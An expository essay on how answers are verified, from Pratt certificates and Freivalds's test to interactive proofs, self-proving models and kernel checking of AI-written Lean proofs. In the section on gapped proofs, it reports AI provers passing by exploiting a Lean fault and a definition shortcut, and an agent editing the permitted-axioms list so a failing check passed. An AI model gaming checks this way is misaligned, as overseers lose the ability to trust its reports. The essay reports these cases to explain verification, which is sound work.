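The number 8,053 is prime, so it has no factors to show. One could prove it is prime by dividing it by each of the 24 primes up to 89 and finding that none goes in exactly, since any factorization of 8,053 would include a number below 90. But for a 100-digit number, the same method would need more than 10⁴⁷ divisions.

Pratt found a certificate that works for every prime. For 8,053, it consists of the number 2 and the prime factorization 8,052 = 2² × 3 × 11 × 61. The checker raises 2 to the power 8,052, and then to the powers 8,052/2, 8,052/3, 8,052/11 and 8,052/61. The checker divides each result by 8,053 and keeps the remainder.

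| Power of 2 | Remainder after division by 8,053 |
|---|---|
| 2⁸⁰⁵² | 1 |
| 2⁴⁰²⁶ | 8,052 |
| 2²⁶⁸⁴ | 3,497 |
| 2⁷³² | 2,180 |
| 2¹³² | 6,694 |

The certificate passes because the first remainder is 1 and none of the others is. To see why this proves that 8,053 is prime, let k be the smallest exponent for which 2ᵏ leaves remainder 1. The first row shows that k divides 8,052. If k were smaller than 8,052, it would also divide one of the other four exponents, and the remainder in that row would also be 1. So k is 8,052, and the powers of 2 leave 8,052 different remainders before they repeat. These must be all the numbers from 1 to 8,052. Suppose 8,053 had a divisor d other than 1 and itself. Some power of 2 would leave remainder d, so d would divide that power of 2. Then d would be even, so 8,053 would be even too, but it is odd.

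The checker also has to confirm that 2, 3, 11 and 61 are prime. Without this step, for example, the number 4 and the factorization 84 = 6 × 14 would pass as a certificate that 85 is prime, even though 85 = 5 × 17. For larger numbers, each prime in the factorization needs its own certificate, and so do the primes in that certificate. Pratt proved that the whole chain takes at most 4 log₂ p lines for a prime p.

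For 8,053, the certificate doesn't save any work, since computing the five powers can take up to 100 multiplications and trial division takes only 24 divisions. For a prime of 100 digits, the certificate has at most 1,328 lines, and checking it takes fewer than 700,000 multiplications, which is very little work for a computer. Whoever supplies the certificate has the hard job, because they have to factor p − 1.

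### Why some true answers may have no short certificate

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Pratt's certificates show that "Is this number prime?" is in NP, and a "no" also has a short certificate, the number's factors. In 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a quick method of answering the question without a certificate, so it is also in P.

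For many yes-or-no questions, only one of the two answers has a known short certificate. One example is whether the points of a graph, some of which are joined by lines, can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A valid colouring certifies a "yes", because the checker can look at each line in turn. Some "no" answers also have short certificates, such as four points that are all joined to one another. But nobody has found a short certificate that works for every "no", and ruling out the colourings of a 100-point graph one by one would mean checking about 5 × 10⁴⁷ of them.

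Such a certificate may not exist. Three-colouring is NP-complete, which means that a quick method for it would give a quick method for every question in NP. Pratt explains that if "no" answers to even one NP-complete question had short certificates, then "no" answers to every question in NP would have them too. Most researchers conjecture that "no" answers to some questions in NP lack them. If they are right, then for any sound and quick checker, some graphs that cannot be three-coloured have no short certificate that the checker would accept. An AI system that correctly reports that a timetable is impossible may therefore be unable to prove it briefly, so the lack of a certificate would not be a sign that the answer is wrong.

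### Algorithms that supply their own evidence

With two colours instead of three, both answers have short certificates. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses this as its first example of a certifying algorithm, which returns each output with a certificate that this particular output is correct. Suppose an organiser wants to seat seven guests, A to G, at a red table and a green table so that no two guests who have quarrelled share a table. The quarrels are A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–A, A–F and F–G.

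The algorithm puts A at the red table and everyone who has quarrelled with A (B, E and F) at the green one. Then, for each guest it has seated, it puts anyone they have quarrelled with at the opposite table and records who caused each placement. C goes to the red table because of B, D because of E, and G because of F. Finally, it checks every quarrel and finds one between C and D, who are both at the red table. Tracing their placements back gives C, B, A and D, E, A. Together with the quarrel between C and D, these form the five-guest loop A–B–C–D–E–A.

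An ordinary program would report only that no seating exists. The certifying program also returns the loop, and the organiser can check that each of its five quarrels is on the list. Guests around the loop have to alternate between the two tables, so after five steps A would have to sit at both, which proves that no seating exists. Only the programmer has to know the theorem that guarantees a loop of odd length whenever a seating is impossible. If a seating does exist, the program returns it as the certificate.

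McConnell and colleagues came to value such evidence after a mistake in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. One of its programs tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that one can draw it on paper without lines crossing. The programmer had implemented a correct algorithm incorrectly, and version 2.0 declared some planar graphs non-planar. Users accepted these results partly because they knew the algorithm was correct. The next version returned certificates. For a non-planar graph, the certificate is a part of the graph that contains one of two known obstacles, such as five points that all connect to one another. For a connected planar graph, it is the order of the lines around each point. The checker uses this order to count f, the number of regions in the drawing, and confirms that n + f = m + 2, where n is the number of points and m the number of lines.

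Proving the program itself correct is usually much harder, and strictly it would also require proofs about the compiler and the processor. A certificate shows only that one output is right, but that is often all a user needs, and the checker may be simple enough to prove correct. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They also prove that any deterministic program can be made to supply a weak kind of certificate with little loss of speed. But their construction requires an existing formal proof that the program is correct, so it doesn't help with programs nobody understands. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the program will succeed next time. If the check fails, the user avoids a possible mistake but still has no answer.

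### Checking an output without a certificate

Some outputs are easy to check even if the program supplies nothing else. Casting out nines, an old method for checking multiplication, replaces each number with the sum of its digits, repeatedly, until one digit is left. For 17 × 24, this gives 8 × 6 = 48, which reduces to 3. The correct answer, 408, also reduces to 3, while 418 reduces to 4 and must be wrong. But 480 also reduces to 3, so the check always misses that error.

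A checker can avoid such permanent blind spots by making random choices. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test of this kind for multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. To multiply an n × n matrix by a list of n numbers, one multiplies the entries of each row by the matching numbers in the list and adds them up. Multiplying two matrices A and B means doing this with A for every column of B, so the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Suppose a program returns a matrix C and claims that it equals A × B. Freivalds's test has four steps:

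1. Make a list r of n entries, tossing a coin to choose 0 or 1 for each.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept if the two final lists are the same.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the program returns 51 in place of 50. If r is (0, 1), step 2 gives (22, 50) and step 3 gives (22, 51), so the test rejects C. If r is (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), so the test misses the error. The test catches this error whenever the second entry of r is 1, which is half the time.

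The test does at least as well on any other error. If C is wrong, it differs from A × B by a nonzero amount d in some row i and column j. The test compares two lists whose ith entries differ by d × rⱼ plus an amount that depends only on the other coin tosses. That amount can cancel d × rⱼ for at most one of the two values of rⱼ. So a wrong matrix passes each round with a probability of at most 1/2, while a right one always passes. The chance that a wrong matrix passes 20 rounds with fresh coin tosses is at most 1 in 1,048,576.

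Each round takes about 3n² steps. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 60 million steps, while schoolbook multiplication takes a billion. By the earlier arithmetic on passed checks, 20 passes multiply the odds that the answer is right by at least a million, so even a very poor source becomes usable. This applies to exact arithmetic. A program that rounds its numbers needs a checker that tolerates small differences, and such a checker may also miss small errors.

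Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of such checks. As McConnell and colleagues describe it, the checker may test an answer by running the program on other inputs. It very probably accepts if the program is right on all inputs, and very probably rejects if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject. McConnell and colleagues object that the theory allows complicated checkers but assumes they contain no mistakes. They prefer that the program supply a certificate, so that the checker can be simple.

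### Proving something by answering questions

Freivalds's test works only if whoever produced C could not predict r. Someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C. Interactive proofs use this unpredictability. A powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier*, who asks questions that depend on chance.

Suppose you are colour-blind and a friend claims that two balls, which look the same to you, have different colours. You hold one in each hand, put them behind your back, and toss a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then you show them again and ask whether you did. Your friend can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical, and will then be right half the time. After twenty right answers in a row, which would happen by luck about once in a million attempts, you have good evidence that the colours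 differ, though you still can't see the difference.

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary certificate to a proof in a book, which the reader cannot question. An interactive proof lets the verifier ask the prover questions, but if those questions were predictable, the prover could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the result would be an ordinary certificate. *iSMC* (2026), which describes a tool that checks system designs and proves its verdicts interactively, notes that interaction gains its power only when the verifier uses randomness.

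According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, Shamir proved in 1992 that every question in the class PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Three-colouring is one of them, because a computer can try one colouring after another and reuse the same memory each time. A prover can therefore convince a quick verifier that a graph has no three-colouring, even if no short written certificate exists. But the theorem places no limit on the prover's computing power, and for a large graph the prover might need more than any real machine has.

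### Models trained to prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to machine learning. It gives the example of a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he can't tell from this average whether his question is of a kind that the model always gets wrong.

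Their solution is to train a model to convince a fixed verifier, which is a program that people have written and proved sound. The verifier has a soundness error s if

Pr[verifier accepts y] ≤ s

for every question, every wrong answer y and every possible prover. The probability comes from the random choices made during the conversation, so it doesn't depend on how common or how hard the question is. A user can trust the verifier without trusting the model, and a new model that is better at deceiving people gains nothing against it.

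The model's guarantee, by contrast, holds only on average. The model is β-self-proving if it convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least β on questions drawn from a particular distribution. It must then answer at least a fraction β − s of those questions correctly. So Bob may still ask a question for which the model cannot prove its answer, but he will know when that happens.

The experiment used a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. A proof consists of two more whole numbers, a and b. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6 and a proof is a = −1, b = 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. No wrong answer can pass, so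 s is 0.

The researchers first trained the model on examples with accepted proofs, a method they call transcript learning. In a second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model attempts its own proofs and learns from those the verifier accepts. In a third method, the training examples also include intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate a and b. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

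| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof | Share of rejected answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 97% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 95% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 65% |

The last column follows from the other two, since every accepted answer is correct. It shows that a failed proof is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. After plain transcript learning, the model got nearly everything right but could not prove almost two fifths of its answers. Requiring proof would have meant discarding many correct answers, but without it a user would have had no warning of the 1.2% that were wrong. After training on intermediate steps, the model could prove nearly all its correct answers, though its accuracy was about one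 percentage point lower than that of the model that gave answers only.

The task is only a demonstration, since any computer can find a greatest common divisor with certainty. The method also needs a separate model for each task and, more seriously, a task for which someone can write a sound verifier. Amit and colleagues report that training large language models with verifier feedback has since become widespread, in a version called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this version, the check often happens only during training, for instance by comparing the model's answer with a known one. The user of the finished model has no known answer and receives no proof, so the user loses the guarantee on each answer even if average accuracy improves.

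Other researchers have tried to do without a hand-written verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well as the prover, which extends the approach to tasks that nobody can specify exactly. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses an existing language model as the verifier and notes that the formal guarantees then no longer hold automatically. Near the limit of its competence, such a model may accept a flawed argument or reject a good one, so the paper measures how well the model's verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. Using a person as the verifier requires assuming that the person can confirm good steps and spot bad ones before becoming too tired. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the verifier checks correctly.

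### Proofs of which model produced an answer

Cryptographic proofs of inference certify that a particular model produced an answer. Inference means running a trained model on an input. A company that sells access to a large model could secretly use a smaller, cheaper one, and its customers might not notice. To rule this out, the company first publishes a commitment, which is a short code calculated from the model's parameters. The company cannot later find different parameters that match the code. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed model produced this output from the customer's input. The customer's computer can check the proof without running the model. In "zero-knowledge" versions, the proof also reveals nothing about the parameters.

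Such proofs build on interactive proofs for ordinary computations. Amit and colleagues describe protocols, for a broad class of computations, in which the prover needs only a realistic amount of computing and the verifier's work grows little faster than the length of the input. The prover can avoid a live exchange by calculating the verifier's "random" questions from its own earlier messages, using a function that scrambles them unpredictably. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that the guarantee then depends on certain computations being too hard to carry out, so it might fail against a prover with unlimited computing power.

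The proof shows that the committed model produced the output, not that the output is true. If the model answers that 17 × 24 is 418, the company can supply a valid proof that it did, even though the correct answer is 408. The same limit applies in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, in which volunteers' computers test enormous numbers. A volunteer's computer sends a certificate that it carried out a Fermat test properly. This test raises 3 to a very large power, divides by the candidate and checks the remainder, which is 1 for every prime larger than 3 but also for some composite numbers. For example, 3⁹⁰ leaves remainder 1 after division by 91, which is 7 × 13, so a valid certificate for this calculation would not show that 91 is prime. When a volunteer found a new candidate in 2024, the project therefore ran a different, conclusive test before announcing it as a prime.

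A proof of inference is still useful to someone who has other grounds for trusting a model. If a hospital has tested a diagnostic model on thousands of scans, the proof shows that an answer came from that model. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the proof also has to cover the random numbers they use. Otherwise the company running the model could generate many answers and send whichever it liked best.

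### Is checking easier than solving?

Much of the hope for certificates rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives examples where this is true and where it isn't. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking someone else's sum. Checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay.

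Theory supports the idea less than people often suppose. By definition, NP contains only questions for which a "yes" is easy to check. Most researchers believe that some of these questions are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. This is the P versus NP problem. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt on the problem in November 2026, in which AI agents proved hundreds of small results in Lean without bringing an answer any closer. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) still listed the problem as unsolved on 28 November.

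One case people cite is a recent proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of certain functions in number theory. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that mathematicians had sought a proof for decades. OpenAI's model found an 8-page proof, and Ben Green later shortened it to 5 pages, which an expert can check in a few hours. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took the existence of such proofs as a strong hint that P and NP differ. It is a weak hint at best, because it shows how hard the proof was for people to find, while P versus NP is about every possible method, and a machine evidently could find this proof. A short proof can also be hard to read. Another mathematician, Bill Banks, wrote a 19-page explanation of the original 8 pages.

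There are also tasks whose answers are easy to produce but can be impossible to check. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. The person who asked for the program can still reject one if it is unclear whether it stops, and ask for one that obviously does, ideally with a proof. This works for tasks in which many answers would do and some of them are easy to check. It fails if the only right answer is hard to confirm, or if every easily checked answer is much worse than the best one.

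The argument is harder to settle when someone may be hiding a flaw. To confirm that a large program has no security hole, a checker has to consider everything an attacker might try, while a dishonest author needs to hide only one hole. But a claim that the program has a hole is often easy to check, because whoever found it can demonstrate an attack. Optimists conclude that one can have other people or AI systems search for flaws and check only what they report. Pessimists answer that this gives no assurance about flaws nobody reports, and that known flaws are only the ones somebody managed to recognise. Demonstrated attacks give some independent evidence, since they can reveal holes that earlier reviewers missed, but they cannot show how many remain.

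Advice is also difficult to check because people often can't say exactly what they want. Suppose someone asks an AI system which of 40 flats to rent. If they could write down exactly how much they value light, quiet and a short commute, a computer could score all 40 and the recommendation would be easy to check. Usually they can't, and they may only discover what matters to them after moving in. More computing power would not supply these missing criteria. Some parts of the advice, such as the rent and the distance to the station, can be checked, but they may not be the parts that matter most to the decision.

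A long-term prediction can be clearly specified before the evidence needed to check it exists. To use Wei's example, proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. A forecast that sea levels will rise by a certain amount by 2060 will be easy to check in 2060, but an engineer has to decide the height of a sea wall now. Even in 2060, a single outcome will be little evidence of whether a forecast of "70% likely" was a good one. The engineer can check the data, the calculation and the forecaster's record today, each of which supports the forecast without proving it.

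Preparation can make some checks easier. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that a good set of tests makes a program much easier to check. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, so this saves work mainly when there are many answers to check. A user with a single new question may have to do all that work to check one answer.

Even when checking an answer is easier than producing it, there can be too many answers for people to check. The software researcher Martin Monperrus notes that a careful reader needs a few hours to evaluate a research paper, while an AI system can draft fifty in that time. He concludes that having machines generate at their speed and humans verify at theirs "will never work". This is a serious problem for prose, designs and advice, which a person has to check and which keep growing in number. His conclusion is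 too strong for answers with certificates, because a program can check those at machine speed too.

Wei expects the gap between these kinds of task to widen. His "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because a developer can let the model make millions of attempts and reward the good ones. If he is right, a model's record on mathematics and code will tend to overstate how good it is at questions whose answers its users cannot check.

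## Having a computer check a formal proof

A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical statement. It spells out every step using the basic rules of logic, so a program can check it with those rules alone, whatever the subject. Writing one used to take so long that few mathematicians tried. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture at about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody will read a proof that long line by line, so anyone who relies on it relies on the program that checked it.

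### What the kernel does

In Lean, every finished proof is an expression, and every statement specifies which expressions would count as proofs of it. For example, to prove "if P and Q, then Q and P", one writes a function that takes a proof of "P and Q" and returns its two parts in the opposite order:

fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

Here h is the proof of "P and Q", h.1 is the part that proves P, and h.2 is the part that proves Q. The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, determines that the new pair proves "Q and P". If the author had written ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, the kernel would have rejected it, because it has a proof of P where the statement needs a proof of Q. Checking a long proof takes millions of such comparisons, along with some calculation and replacing defined terms with their definitions.

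People and AI systems seldom write these expressions directly. They write shorter commands, such as an instruction to use induction, and a much larger part of Lean called the elaborator turns the commands into an expression. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), calls the elaborator "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The kernel should reject the result if the elaborator or the AI model that wrote the commands makes a mistake, so neither has to be reliable.

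Several other things do have to work properly for a passed check to mean what it says. Together they form the trusted base.

| Part of the trusted base | What could go wrong | What people do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A programming mistake lets a wrong step through | Recheck the proof with kernels that other people wrote |
| Logic | The rules themselves lead to a contradiction | Show that set theory can reproduce the rules |
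| Axioms | The proof assumes something false or unproved | List every axiom that the theorem uses |
| Compiler and runtime | The running program differs from the kernel's source code | Use kernels built with different compilers |
| Operating system and hardware | A fault or a malicious program changes the verdict | Repeat the check on other machines, in isolation |

Mathematics in Lean normally uses three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof choose an element from any nonempty collection. The third makes equivalent objects equal once a mathematician has grouped them into classes. As for the logic, Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translated set theory into a type theory like Lean's. Werner also translated a version of that type theory into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that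 version of the type theory would therefore also give a contradiction in the extended set theory, where mathematicians have looked for one for decades.

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. But Lean can export the complete expression to a file, and anyone can write another program to check it. The de Bruijn criterion requires that a small independent program be able to recheck any proof. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began the proof-checking project Automath in the 1960s. The main independent checker for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena had 36 checkers by December 2026.

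### Proofs that compile with a gap in them

Lean lets people leave a step of a long proof for later by writing the placeholder "sorry", which it accepts as a proof of anything. A file containing the placeholder compiles without error, so *SorryDB* (2026), a collection of unfinished statements for testing AI provers, warns that a successful build is not enough to show that a proof is complete. Besides a successful build, its test requires that the number of placeholders has fallen by exactly one and that the remaining gaps are unchanged.

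Searching for the word isn't enough either. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested three small prover models on four sets of problems. One model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, seemed to solve 44 of the 659 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university mathematics competition. All 44 proofs compiled, and the usual scan for the placeholder found nothing. Vamshi and Yang then ran a Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem uses. They rejected 19 of the proofs because the list included the axiom behind "sorry", a result Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) mention in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. One of Lean's proof-search commands had a known fault that could leave a gap without reporting it, and the model's proofs relied on this fault.

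| How the model searched | Attempts per problem | Proofs that compiled | Left after the audit | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

With 128 attempts, guided search produced more than twice as many rejected proofs as independent attempts did, but also more than twice as many proofs overall, so the share rejected hardly changed. The audit found such proofs only from DeepSeek's model on PutnamBench, not from the other two models or on the other three sets, so 43% is not the error rate of AI proofs in general. The kernel correctly recorded the gap, but the usual tests did not check that record.

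The list of axioms doesn't show an assumption that the author wrote into the theorem as a condition, or a definition that makes the statement easier to prove than it should be. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a case where a group of AI agents used a shortcut in a definition to get 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted.

An agent that can edit the check can defeat it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents formalized part of a result about interactive proofs with quantum provers. At every build, a program compared the axioms behind the main theorems with a list of permitted ones. When this check failed during an automated repair session, an agent added the placeholder for a missing proof step to the list, and the check passed. An audit revealed the change 14 minutes later, and a later edit restored the list and supplied the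 missing proof. It is safest for the person relying on the proof to keep the list where the agent writing the proof cannot change it.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper explaining it.

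Buzzard's first question, whether the formal statement is faithful, was unusually easy to answer here. Alpöge had used Mathlib's statement, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described in print the year before. Buzzard's other questions, listed in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether Lean's kernel has bugs.

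Checking that a very large formal proof compiles takes powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, as he recounts on Xena. He told the company that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. He also worked in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, because compiling Lean code can run other programs, including ones that delete files.

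The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Schiller (2026) got the same result in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, using a less powerful machine with 20 cores that took 52 hours. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

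**Does it prove the stated theorem?** A theorem's name may not match what its code states, and an earlier file may have changed a definition that the statement uses. Members of the community therefore wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statements without proofs. Two independently written programs compared these statements with what Alpöge's code proves, and both found that they matched. The main theorem is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Schiller also wrote this out in full as a new theorem, and Lean accepted Alpöge's result as a proof of it.

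Sutherland confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Without this check, a doctored copy of Mathlib could have changed the meaning of "zeta function" in both files, and the comparison would still have succeeded. The main theorem and the release's four other theorems, which extend it to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, use only Lean's three standard axioms.

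**Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?** No one can rule this out by running the same kernel again, so people ran others. Most of them worked from an export of the proof, a file of about 62 GB that contains no code to execute. Anything malicious in the original files could therefore not interfere with the check. These were the verdicts on Sutherland's page by 22:05 UTC on the first day:

| Checker | What it is | Verdict |
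|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | The official kernel without the rest of Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | An independent kernel in Rust | Accepted the export after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | A kernel in Lean that closely follows the official one | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| con-leche, newest version | A kernel in Lean with a proof of its own soundness | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations after 3 minutes on 64 threads |
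| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36 | Older version, and its translation into Rust | Declined, because they did not support one type that the proof used |

The last row shows incompleteness, which does not affect soundness. Those versions gave no verdict on a proof they could not handle, whereas a carelessly written checker might have accepted it. The official kernel was still checking the export that evening. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that it had accepted the export too, along with con-ron and several checkers from other contributors, and certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

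Sutherland and Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, both had Claude Code, an Anthropic agent, run the checks (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A reader might well object to this after the episode with the list of permitted axioms. But Sutherland published the commands, the logs and a digital fingerprint of each file so that others could repeat the runs on exactly the same proof. If the agent had misreported the outcome, the error would have gone unnoticed only if everyone who reran the checks had missed it.

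On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. At 100 lines an hour, someone could read it in 19 working weeks, while the original would take more than 80 years. Rubinstein checked this version as well. All 794 files compiled, the proof used the same three axioms, and six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. His computer cluster did not allow the usual sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. The short proof reworks the argument of the long one, so it is not fully independent evidence. It still makes it less likely that the original depended on an obscure bug, because whatever exploited the bug would have had to survive the rewriting and pass every kernel again.

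### A condition that is always true

Nielsen, the critic of OpenAI's Connes result, also criticized this proof. Nielsen found that the code defines a geometric condition as "True", so everything meets it. Nielsen concludes that the kernel has certified only the empty statement that the Riemann hypothesis equals the Riemann hypothesis.

Schiller traced all 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items on which the proof depends and confirmed the observation. The proof depends on the empty condition, eight steps below the main theorem, and not on a more demanding version elsewhere in the code. But the conclusion does not follow, because a proof of "if True, then P" also proves P. A theorem is worthless if it depends on a condition that nothing can meet, but this theorem has no conditions.

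Nielsen also objected that the code defines some intermediate quantities to be exactly what the argument needs. Schiller answers with an example. To prove that 2xy ≤ x² + y², let H be (x² + y²)/2. Since (x − y)² is never negative, xy ≤ H. By definition, H ≤ (x² + y²)/2. Combining the two inequalities and doubling gives the result. H has no meaning of its own, and the second inequality is trivial, but the proof is valid.

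The names in the code may still suggest more geometry than it contains, which matters to anyone hoping to learn from it why the hypothesis is true. Schiller claims only that the objection fails, and relies on others for the independent kernels. Since the kernels all accepted the proof, a critic would need to identify a wrong step that they all let through, or a fault in Mathlib's statement.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

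Four months earlier, on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof contained no placeholder, and two kernels, Lean's official one and a week-old copy of nanoda, accepted it.

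De Moura's postmortem explains that when the kernel processed a certain complicated kind of definition, it failed to check one part, so a meaningless expression there could go unnoticed. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", the statement that is never true. Every statement follows from a false one, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False will accept a proof of anything. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, because the elaborator catches the bad expression. To get a false proof accepted, someone had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

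Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept the kind of expression found there. Its developer had fixed that bug a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

The case shows why multiplying error rates can understate the risk. If each of two kernels accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a million. That estimate holds for proofs with accidental mistakes, but someone looking for a false proof that passes can study both programs and search for an expression that both accept. A capable AI model can search for a long time.

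Daniel Selsam of OpenAI soon found more bugs in Lean's kernel using an AI system that specializes in cybersecurity, and the developers fixed them all. Nanoda caught every one of these bugs. Some people suggested removing the feature that lets programs send definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura rejects this because the kernel would still have to catch bad input from an attacker, who might write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory.

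### Kernels with a proof of their own

Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker whose acceptance of a proof would establish that the proof was correct. In July 2026 he had Claude build one that justified each step in a simpler system based on set theory. It would have been a certifying program, producing separate evidence for each proof it accepted. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he gave it up after a few weeks.

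Its successor, con-leche, comes with a general proof. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so all of it can be interpreted as true statements about sets. Since no model makes False true, con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz case without slowing the kernel down. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

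The guarantee still rests on assumptions. One is that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Another is that the official kernel correctly accepted the proof about con-leche, even though doubts about that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. The proof also covers con-leche's source code, while the computer runs a compiled version, so a mistake in Lean's compiler or in the software that handles large numbers could still make the result wrong.

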